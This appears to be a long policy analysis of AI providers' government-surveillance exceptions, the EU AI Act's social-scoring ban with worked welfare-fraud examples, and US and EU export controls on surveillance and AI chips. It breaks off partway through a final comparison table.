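OpenAI must review and approve any use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. It judges these requests by a separate document, *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. The principles generally allow intelligence operations, investigations and military operations, but exclude mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and attempts to evade the law or oversight.

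OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance by four kinds of conduct:

- "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring
- inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them
- retaliating against people who lawfully exercise their rights
- fabricating or manipulating evidence

The definition protects a government's own population and anyone else within its jurisdiction.

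The word "unauthorized" seems to have different meanings in the usage policy and the principles. Under the usage policy, customers need authorisation from the people whose information they monitor. In the principles, it seems to mean without legal authority, since the same passage accepts that states need to collect information "under appropriate limits". On that reading, a programme that covers the whole population is not mass domestic surveillance if the law permits it and sets some limits. A secret court repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether the court's conditions were strict enough. The NSA's recording of almost every mobile call in the Bahamas would fall outside the definition because the callers were abroad.

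The other three items do not depend on legal authority. An agency with a warrant for every message in the country would still be barred from using OpenAI's models to infer people's religion and then deny them jobs. The principles also forbid automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest. OpenAI says an official must exercise real judgement over each such decision.

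OpenAI says it leaves so much to governments because they answer to voters and courts, and it does not. It argues in its principles that elected institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how states use AI. OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies, but admits that some important allies do not fit "a democracy-based framework". For those countries, strategic alignment may count but should not be enough on its own. OpenAI also considers human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use, and may end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment".

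The argument is only as strong as the oversight in the customer's country. OpenAI accepts this, saying it should not deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". If kept, that commitment could exclude more surveillance than OpenAI's definition does, because many intelligence agencies have weak oversight.

OpenAI expects its approvals to build up a body of "case law", as in the common law, where each judgment guides later ones. Anyone can read a court's judgments, but OpenAI makes no promise to publish its precedents. It promises only to share them "with the company", as far as law and security allow. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it treats similar governments alike.

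### What does Anthropic allow?

Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. Its 2024 policy contained the same provision. Anthropic announced that year that it had already made exceptions letting "carefully selected" agencies, which it did not name, use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity.

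All other restrictions still applied to those agencies, including the bans on censorship, disinformation and weapons design. A later version of the published exceptions also lists domestic surveillance as still forbidden. The original announcement applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a rating Anthropic gave to models without seriously dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's strongest argument is that warning of an attack can save lives, and that its exception is narrower than a general permission for lawful use. But the exception covers foreign intelligence analysis, which includes using Claude to search communications collected in bulk abroad with no suspect in mind. The examples in the announcement suggest more focused work, but the exception's wording does not require it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic most clearly protects people inside the customer's own country.

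### Exceptions at other companies

Meta's Llama 3 policy bans use for "military, warfare" and "espionage". But in November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Oracle, as TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* reported. Meta's examples were mundane, such as summarising aircraft maintenance documents. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites any government agency whose plans would break the policy to write in, and Meta considers each request. It also confirms that Meta cannot see what people type into a downloaded model, so Meta is unlikely to find out if an agency breaks the policy without writing in.

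SpaceXSI bans "espionage" without qualification, although the Pentagon offered xAI, among other companies, a $200 million contract. Espionage is a large part of what intelligence agencies do. Either the company means something narrower by the word, or its government customers have different terms.

Mistral puts more weight on choosing customers than on restricting what they do. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "our responsibility is of course to choose who we work with" and promised states "total sovereignty over weapons operation", according to a May 2026 report by the news agency AFP, carried by Space War. Mensch was talking about weapons, but a provider that took the same approach to surveillance could only decide whether to sell to a government, and would have no say after the sale.

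### Why did Google drop its pledge on surveillance?

Usage policies bind customers, but Google also used to make promises about its own conduct. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company published a set of AI principles. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". In 2024, Google's *Explore our Privacy Policy, Terms of Service and AI Principles* still referred to "specific application areas we will not pursue".

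Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and that countries were now competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments to support national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

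This argument explains the end of the weapons pledge better than the end of the surveillance pledge. A democracy may well need weapons that contain AI. But Google's old surveillance pledge ruled out only what violated international norms, and the company still says it will respect international law and human rights. If the norms were too vague to apply because states disagree about what they permit, that was a reason to define the pledge more precisely rather than drop it.

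The practical effect of the change is hard to measure. Google's usage policy still forbids tracking people without consent, a rule that dates from less than two months before the change. But Google can waive that rule when it judges that the public benefits outweigh the harm, and the old list had no such exception. Some Google staff still object to military work, and the AFP report in Space War described protests by DeepMind employees against sales to Israeli and US forces.

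### What can outsiders learn about exceptions?

None of the nine sets of terms requires the provider to publish the exceptions it grants, so most public information about them comes from announcements, resellers and the press. Carahsoft, a company that sells software to US agencies, publishes terms under which its government customers must help Anthropic verify who they are and how they use Claude. An agency buying through this ordinary channel therefore accepts Anthropic's usage policy, but Carahsoft's terms don't show what agencies that negotiated their own terms agreed to.

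Government officials also complain about the uncertainty. *White House officials reportedly frustrated by Anthropic's law enforcement AI limits* reports that officials anonymously told the news site Semafor that Anthropic's terms were vague and that they worried the company enforced them according to politics. The limits affected contractors who work for law enforcement agencies, and in some cases Claude was the only model cleared for top-secret work through Amazon's government cloud. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that OpenAI's rules at the time restricted only "unauthorized monitoring", which might allow legal monitoring.

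The officials stood to benefit from looser terms, and the reports contain no example of a politically motivated refusal. Anthropic could not easily disprove the charge either, because it keeps its decisions on individual government requests private.

Companies' own records of policy changes are not a reliable guide. In January 2024 The Intercept noticed that OpenAI had deleted an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI's changelog describes that revision as an effort to make the policies clearer and give "more service-specific guidance". Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, but that total does not show whether any belonged to state customers.

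Providers have reason to keep some details of their exceptions secret, because publishing them could show an adversary which agency uses which model, and for what. But a provider could publish a yearly count of its exceptions, with the type of agency and the clause it waived for each, without revealing any operation. US intelligence agencies already publish a comparable figure each year, the number of foreigners they target under Section 702.

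## What does the EU's ban on social scoring cover?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of AI practices outright, including social scoring under Article 5(1)(c). The social scoring ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It binds an agency that uses a scoring system even if the provider's terms do not mention scoring, and a provider that waives its usage policy for a government cannot waive the ban by contract. Unlike Anthropic's rule, the ban has no exception for scores that people know about or agree to.

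The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, gives the most detailed guide to the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission wants authorities to read the Article 5 bans narrowly, since breaking them interferes most with other people's freedom and brings the highest fines.

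### When does the ban apply?

The ban applies only when all three of these conditions hold.

1. Someone supplies an AI system in the EU or uses one there.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
3. The score leads to worse treatment of a person or group. That treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

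Either kind of treatment is enough, and some scores lead to both.

Suppose a welfare agency in an EU country wants to find people who wrongly claim a household allowance. It builds a model from five years of its own records on claims, declared incomes, changes of address and past overpayments. The model gives each claimant a score from 0 to 100, and inspectors check the files of the 2% with the highest scores.

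The agency uses an AI system in the EU, and it doesn't matter that its own staff built it. If it had bought the system, the ban would also apply to the supplier. The ban covers private companies, such as insurers and lenders, as well as public bodies.

The system also evaluates people. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. "Classification" is broader than "evaluation", because sorting people into groups doesn't require judging them.

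The phrase "over a certain period of time" excludes a one-off rating based on a single situation, but a rating based on five years of records easily meets the requirement. The Commission's example is a refugee camp where cameras and motion sensors record migrants over time and a system assesses who may try to abscond.

Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include income, family, health, address and type of car. The Act covers them whether they are known, inferred or predicted. In the agency's files, a declared income is a known characteristic. If the model is used to work out from two addresses that a couple lives together, that is an inferred characteristic, and the probability of fraud is a predicted one.

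The claimants with high scores are also treated worse, even if the inspectors find nothing wrong. The European Commission distinguishes "detrimental" treatment, which causes some harm, from "unfavourable" treatment, which only has to be worse than what other people get. Its example of unfavourable treatment is picking people out for extra inspections on suspicion of fraud. Rewards can count too, because moving some people up a housing list moves others down. The system only has to be capable of causing such treatment, so nobody needs to have suffered it yet.

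The agency can't avoid the ban just by having an official make the final decision. The Commission says the score need not be the only cause of the treatment, as long as it plays "a sufficiently important role", but gives no percentage or test for this. In the example, even if an inspector reads every file carefully, the score has already determined which files the inspector sees.

Buying the score from another organisation doesn't exempt the buyer from the ban either. In 2023, the Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under data protection law in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains.

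So far, the agency's score has met almost every part of the definition. The score is still lawful, because the data came from running the same benefit and checking a file is a proportionate response to signs of fraud. The Commission accepts that making sure benefits go to the right people is a legitimate aim.

Now suppose the agency adds claimants' social media activity and the nationality of their spouses. The inspections don't change, but the score now falls under the ban. The Commission lists both kinds of data among those with "no apparent connection or relevance" to benefit fraud.

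The agency could reply that some posts are relevant. For example, a claimant who says they live alone might post photographs of a home they share with a partner. This argument is reasonable, because the Commission judges whether two contexts are related partly by whether the data is relevant. It might justify checking one claimant's public posts after a specific tip, but it is a poor justification for running every claimant's posts through a model, and it does not justify using the spouse's nationality.

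Finally, suppose the agency goes back to its own records but immediately stops payments to people with high scores and demands a full year's allowance back over a missing signature. The data now comes from the right context, but the ban applies again because the treatment is out of proportion to the mistake. The Commission modelled its example of this kind of harm on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

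### How does the Commission separate banned scores from lawful ones?

The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line. The lawful ones also have to comply with other EU and national law.

| Area | Banned | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Choosing tax returns for inspection using people's social habits or internet connections | Using relevant data, such as income and assets |
| Lending | Deciding on a housing loan from unrelated personal characteristics | Scoring credit from income, expenses and debts |
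| Insurance | Pricing life insurance from unrelated spending data that a bank collected | Raising a driver's premium in proportion to speeding recorded by a device in the car |
| Refugee camps | Predicting from cameras and sensors who may abscond, if the other conditions hold | Using data on behaviour in the camp to decide on resettlement or employment |

The Commission also imagines a government that rates citizens on their social lives, online activity, purchases and whether they pay bills on time. People with low scores have trouble using public services, travelling, renting a flat and finding work. This scheme would break the rule in both ways, because the data comes from unrelated parts of life and the penalties are excessive. It resembles the popular picture of China's social credit system more than the system researchers have described.

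A smaller example is a municipality that scores its residents' trustworthiness and takes benefits away from those with low scores, for reasons that include too little volunteering, late library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day. This is very close to the invented city's civic score, which Anthropic's published policy arguably allowed because the city had written to every household. The EU ban would apply to the city's scheme despite the letters.

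The EU also handles taxi and holiday-rental ratings differently from Anthropic. The European Commission excludes customers' ratings of drivers and hosts from the ban because these only add up human opinions. The ban can still apply if an AI system combines the ratings with other information to evaluate people. This seems better than allowing any score that comes with a notice, because the rule depends on what the score is rather than on whether someone sent a notice.

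The refugee camp example is less convincing. Whether someone followed the rules in a camp is weak evidence of how well they would do a job, since a camp is very different from a workplace. The Commission states that the data is relevant but does not explain why.

Police may score people using data about their behaviour in many settings, provided that the data is relevant to preventing or prosecuting crime and the resulting treatment is proportionate under criminal and police law. How much the ban on using data from unrelated contexts restricts police therefore depends heavily on how broadly they interpret relevance.

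Legislators had a good reason not to ban all scoring, since a flat ban would have ruled out credit checks and ordinary fraud detection. The Commission says that lawful scoring often rests on a law that specifies which data officials may use. Critics can fairly object that a government could write whatever data it wanted into such a law. But national laws also have to comply with EU law, and listing the data in a statute does not guarantee that a system will survive a legal challenge. The Dutch SyRI system had such a list, and a court still ruled against it. According to the Commission, Poland dropped a system for scoring unemployed people after it was found to be unconstitutional.

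If an authority investigates, the provider and the deployer must each show that their part of the system is legitimate and explain how it works, what data it uses and why its treatment of people is proportionate. This helps people with low scores, who would rarely have enough information to prove that the system is illegitimate.

### Which other bans affect state monitoring?

Four other bans in Article 5 matter to police and security agencies:

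- predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, except in narrowly defined cases such as a search for a missing person or an imminent terrorist threat

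The word "solely" could leave the same loophole here as in OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules. The Commission tries to close it by requiring any extra element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". For example, it says a police tool that rates children's risk of violence by their links to siblings or friends with high ratings is likely to break the rule.

*Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists exclusions from the ban on crime prediction, including predictions about places rather than people and predictions about administrative offences. Ireland and Denmark also have treaty terms that let them opt out of some of the rules on police use of AI.

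The Office of Civic Order, the invented agency looking for protest organisers, could collect and read everyone's posts and link them to benefit files and phone locations without breaking any of these bans. Its first clear problem under Article 5 would come when it graded every adult and put those with high grades under closer surveillance. Data protection law would apply to the earlier steps and could well forbid them, but it is a separate law with different fines.

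### What falls outside the Act?

The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on purpose, so it can cover a private contractor working for an intelligence service but not a police force investigating ordinary crime. Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, must follow the Act.

The word "exclusively" in the Act's national security exemption matters for companies that sell general-purpose AI. The European Commission gives the example of a company that offers a facial recognition system for both police work and national security. The company has to make the system comply because the Act covers police work, but an intelligence agency can still use it for national security without following the Act's rules.

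If the agency later lends the system to the police, the Act applies to that use, and the police have to make sure the system complies before they use it. A provider therefore can't rely on the exclusion for a model that anyone can buy, though it probably could for a version that it built and supplied only for an intelligence service.

Legislators excluded national security partly because the EU treaties leave it to each member state, so an EU law regulating spy agencies would have been open to challenge. The Act's preamble also cites the particular needs of security work and the national rules that already govern it. For military uses, the preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework.

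The case against the exclusion is that it removes the ban where a state's power over individuals is greatest and least visible. The Chinese government has defended its measures in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism, and preventing terrorism is central to the Court of Justice's definition of national security. If an EU state ran a similar platform purely for its security service, Article 5 would not prohibit it. Human rights law and the national constitution would still apply, but the people on the list might never learn they had a reason to go to court.

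A government can't call just anything national security, though. The Court of Justice defines the term as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including from activities that could seriously destabilise a country. The definition excludes road safety and the running of the courts, and a protest against a fuel tax would normally fall well short of it. In a 2020 case brought by Privacy International, the Court held that a state can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. These limits help only if someone finds out about the system and challenges it.

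The legislators' reasons explain why the EU left the question to its member states, but they don't show that scoring a whole population is acceptable when a security service does it.

The ban's second gap is geographic. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, shows that the Act covers providers who supply AI systems in the EU, wherever the providers are based. It also covers deployers based in the EU, and organisations elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU. A European company that built a scoring system solely for a government outside Europe would normally escape the ban if nobody used the system or its output in the EU. Export rules might still stop the sale.

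The Act also has smaller exclusions for research and development before a system reaches the market, and for some uses by foreign authorities that cooperate with EU police and courts under agreements with adequate safeguards. Free and open-source AI systems are generally excluded too, but not if they fall under Article 5, so a company can't avoid the ban by giving a social scoring system away.

### What does the ban require of general-purpose AI providers?

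The provider of a general-purpose model usually can't tell in advance what a customer will do with it, because the model uses the same abilities to write poetry and to grade citizens. Paragraphs 40 and 41 of the European Commission's guidelines address this problem, mainly for companies that supply a complete general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, rather than a bare model that an integrator builds into something else. The Act treats a model as one component of an AI system.

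Under paragraph 40, providers should not supply systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way or to be used directly for a prohibited purpose. They should build in effective and verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, to the extent that this is feasible and proportionate, so an internal promise to be careful would not be enough. Providers should also forbid prohibited uses in their contracts and tell deployers what human oversight the system needs.

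As written, some of the published policies described earlier don't meet that last request. Google, Amazon, SpaceXSI and Mistral have no clause on social scoring, although Mistral is based in the EU. A general requirement to obey the law might be enough to meet the request, and the guidelines are not binding. But adding a specific clause would take a provider little effort. A government exception in a provider's usage policy also can't make social scoring lawful in the EU.

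Paragraph 41 covers cases where a provider can do less because a ban depends on the system's specific purpose. The Commission's example is a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions. Using it on employees is usually illegal, but the provider may not know where the customer is using it, or whether a medical or safety exception applies. The provider may then have to rely mainly on its contract and instructions. Where appropriate, it may also monitor whether customers follow the restriction, depending on how it supplies the system and what information it has.

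This monitoring must not become "a general monitoring of the activities of the deployers", but the Commission expects a provider to act once it knows that a particular customer is misusing the system. The provider may learn of the misuse from a report, or from its own checks if it runs the system on its own platform.

Social scoring does not fit clearly under either paragraph. The Commission's list of bans that depend on a very specific purpose starts with crime prediction and omits social scoring, which suggests that the Commission expects providers to do more about social scoring than set contract terms. But whether the welfare agency's score was lawful depended on where the data came from and what happened to people afterwards, and the provider might not see either. Requests to grade named people by how good or loyal they are would be easier to recognise. A provider could reasonably refuse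 those by default and examine ordinary fraud scoring more closely before allowing it.

How much a provider can do also depends on the way a government gets the model. If the provider runs the model itself, it can investigate a report of misuse and close the account. If the model runs on an air-gapped network, the provider receives no usage data, so its duty to act on what it knows may rarely apply. The guidelines do not say whether a provider should refuse to supply a model in a form that prevents it from learning about misuse.

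### Who enforces the ban, and how big are the fines?

The highest fine for breaking an Article 5 ban is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EU institutions face fines of up to €1.5 million. Each member state decides whether and how far to fine its own public authorities. If a state decides not to, a court or regulator there could fine the supplier of a banned scoring system but not the public agency that used it.

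National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the bans. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, and any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. If the problem crosses borders, the Commission can decide whether the system is prohibited, so that the same rule applies in every country.

Responsibility for the bans may be divided even within one country. In Denmark, the digital government agency handles the ban on social scoring and the data protection authority handles the ban on crime prediction, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. A single system can violate both bans. The European Commission gives the example of a tax authority that uses dual nationality, place of birth and number of children to predict which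 taxpayers will commit tax crimes.

Many countries were slow to set up their authorities. Member states had until August 2025 to name them, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

The Commission has more direct power over the companies that develop general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models, require changes and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers cover model providers' duties, and the law firm says the Commission can now also enforce the rules on prohibited practices. McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *EU to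 crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, that the office was adding 38 staff and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at technology companies.

There has been little enforcement so far. The Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action over social scoring. It dated the authorities' powers from August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said in May 2026 that the rules on enforcing the bans would apply only from August 2026. The dates probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect a year before its chapter on market surveillance. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the Danish agency had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, which looked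 at how businesses use AI, not at government scoring.

With so few investigations, the absence of fines doesn't show whether agencies are obeying the ban. The ban may also have had effects that outsiders would probably never hear about, such as a government dropping a scoring plan after its lawyers read Article 5.

### What did the 2026 amendment change?

Scoring systems that the ban doesn't cover can still be "high-risk" under the Act, a category that includes AI that helps decide who gets essential public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Some deployers also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The welfare agency's original score, built only on benefit records, would probably be high-risk.

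These duties were due to start for such systems in August 2026. In July the EU adopted an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that postponed many of them to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For systems that help decide on public benefits, the new date is 2 December 2027. The amendment kept the ban on social scoring and, from 2 December 2026, also bans AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

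The delay also weakens one of the European Commission's arguments against further bans. In a 2025 consultation with 547 responses, just over 10% of respondents asked for additions to Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices. Some wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration control, which the Act treats as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need for additions because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people, but such evidence could not have existed because the rules had not yet started to apply. The Commission promised to keep the matter under review. Most member states also thought it was too early to change the list.

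Until December 2027, a welfare agency in the EU can use its own records to score claimants for fraud risk without meeting the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight. It still has to follow data protection law, which gives claimants a right to meaningful information about the logic behind some automated decisions.

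## What do export controls stop?

The EU's ban on social scoring rarely applies to a system that a company builds for a government outside the EU, but export controls may. An export control is a law that makes a company get a licence from its own government before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A sale can need a licence for any of three reasons:

- The product is on a control list.
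- The customer is on a list of restricted buyers, so even ordinary products need a licence.
- The seller knows that the customer will put the product to a forbidden use.

End-use controls restrict who can receive a product or what it can be used for, and they can apply to a product that is on no control list. These are the export controls that matter most to AI providers, because neither the United States nor the EU currently has general-purpose language models on its control list.

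### The US Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American export controls. It keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that the government reasonably believes are acting against US national security or foreign policy, or may do so. BIS can also list an address, for example when several listed companies share one.

In October 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the Entity List against surveillance in Xinjiang. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were police bodies, made up of the region's Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The local bureaus included the one in Aksu, the source of the leaked list of detainees that Human Rights Watch studied. The other eight organisations were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision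 and Dahua, the voice recognition company iFlytek, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. BIS said all 28 were implicated in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and "high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

Anyone sending these organisations an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, however ordinary the item. BIS refuses licences by default, except for a few categories such as protection against chemical and biological agents. The rule applies whether the listed organisation is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. A committee of several government departments can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so listings tend to last.

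Export controls have a gap for subsidiaries of listed organisations. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a US provider can sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed surveillance company if the listed parent has no part in the deal.

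### Police equipment and the 2024 proposals

To promote human rights abroad, the United States also requires licences for "crime control and detection" products, according to CustomsMobile's *Crime control and detection*, a copy of the rule checked in February 2026. These are mostly traditional police tools, such as fingerprint equipment and lie detectors. Since October 2020, officials reviewing licence applications have also considered whether a product could enable human rights abuses, including through censorship and surveillance, under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020). But officials only review sales that need a licence, and most sales of language models don't.

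In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed a rule that would have changed this for some customers. It would have controlled exports to foreign security services and the "support" that Americans give them. It would also have added two kinds of facial recognition technology to the control list. Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024) describes these as systems designed for mass surveillance and for scanning crowds.

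There is no sign that BIS has adopted the proposal. Public comments closed in September 2024. In February 2026, an independent tracker of US regulations still listed the companion proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), on foreign military and intelligence users, as proposed.

The control on support would have mattered more to AI providers than the one on facial recognition. A company that runs a model on its own servers may send only the model's answers abroad, so a rule about shipping products hardly affects it, but a rule about helping a foreign security service could.

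### What happened to the controls on model weights?

For a few months in 2025, the United States had a rule on paper that would have covered the most capable language models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, it applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and required a licence for exports worldwide. A provider that wanted to install such a model on a foreign ministry's own servers would have had to consider whether it needed a licence.

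BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. It rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. The rescission also deleted the control list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule was meant to manage who got advanced AI, not to protect people from their own governments, but it would have let US officials review some of these sales.

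### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The same November 2026 rule added a control on computing power. US companies already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries anywhere, as guidance confirmed that May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) restricts such rentals.

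An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in an embargoed country or Macau. A data centre that starts supplying them later needs a licence too. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one, or they may face export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. US companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

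The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and precision, counted across linked data centres. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far too few to train a leading model but far more than it takes to read a population's messages. If two million adults each write 10,000 words a year, one server with eight H100s, reading 10,000 words a second (a plausible speed for a mid-sized model), would read all 20 billion words in about 23 days.

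The export rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could slow the development of new models in China without preventing a Chinese agency from monitoring people with an existing one. BIS wrote the rule to address other dangers, which it lists as weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. US chip policy has also both tightened and loosened this year. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips going to China.

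### Does a language model count as a surveillance product in the EU?

The EU controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, through Regulation 2021/821. Article 5 of that regulation, which is separate from Article 5 of the AI Act, covers surveillance products that are not on the EU's control list when they may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

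Article 5 covers only products that are "specially designed" for watching people covertly through data from computer or telecoms systems, whether the product gathers that data or analyses it. The Commission published guidelines on these terms in October 2024, which appear in the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024).

A language model that reads posts from a social network is analysing data from a computer system, so it meets that part of the definition.

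Whether the surveillance is covert is harder to say. The test is whether people could objectively expect it. Under the guidelines, surveillance can be covert even in a public place if someone diverts the data to a purpose people don't know about. People who post publicly expect strangers to read their posts, but they don't normally expect a ministry to score their loyalty. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, doubt that facial recognition using visible street cameras would count as covert. An exporter could make the same argument about public posts.

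The remaining part of the definition, "specially designed", covers only products developed mainly for covert surveillance, though they may have other uses. OpenAI and Anthropic did not develop ChatGPT or Claude mainly to spy on people. A general-purpose language model is therefore not a cyber-surveillance item, even if a customer uses it only for covert surveillance.

A product that contains a language model can be a cyber-surveillance item. The guidelines give the example of ordinary video cameras, which don't qualify by themselves but might as part of a system that includes AI. An integrator that combined a language model with intercepted messages and sold the result to a secret police force would very probably be exporting a cyber-surveillance item. A provider that trained a special version of its model to find disloyal messages would probably be exporting one too.

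EU governments have kept such rules narrow for fear of disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity tools, according to SIPRI. The worry is reasonable, because security staff and spies use some of the same software. But a general-purpose model's main purpose is a poor guide to what it can do. It can sort a million posts by political opinion even though its developers never planned for that.

### What must an EU exporter do?

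Under Article 5, a company exporting a surveillance product needs a licence if the authorities tell it that the product may be intended for a forbidden use. If the company finds this out for itself, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

The duty to notify starts only when the company has "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, not when it merely knows that misuse is possible. But the company can't avoid the duty by asking no questions. Under the Council of the European Union's guidelines, it should check what the product can do, how the buyer plans to use it, and the state of human rights in the country. Warning signs include marketing that mentions covert surveillance, past abuse of a similar product, and a buyer with close links to a repressive government.

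The forbidden uses cover much population monitoring. Internal repression includes arbitrary detention and other major violations of human rights, and officials normally treat systematic or widespread violations as serious. A plan to rank every citizen by loyalty and detain those at the bottom would be a forbidden use. It is harder to determine whether the controls cover the product at all.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

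The EU's control list draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement under which 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most EU countries, agree on common lists of arms and dual-use products to control. China is not a member. Each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Since 2013 the EU has added five categories of surveillance tool to its list, including equipment for intercepting phone calls and software for breaking into devices. According to SIPRI, all of these are made specifically for police and intelligence agencies, and none is a general-purpose technology. Switzerland has proposed adding tools that trick phone networks into revealing people's locations, but SIPRI thought in 2024 that political divisions made agreement unlikely soon. Germany and Spain have put systems for storing intercepted data on their own national lists.

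### A ministry that ranks citizens by loyalty

Suppose the interior ministry that oversees the Office of Civic Order, the invented agency that was looking for protest organisers, wants to rank citizens' posts by loyalty to the government. The country is outside the EU and the United States, and neither has an embargo against it. The ministry rents access to a general-purpose model that runs on the provider's servers. It could also have the provider install the model's weights on the ministry's servers, or download a free model.

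| How the ministry gets the model | US rules if the ministry is not on the Entity List | US rules if it is on the list | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a hosted model | No licence needed | Probably no licence needed for access alone | Unclear whether this is an export, but an ordinary model falls outside Article 5 anyway |
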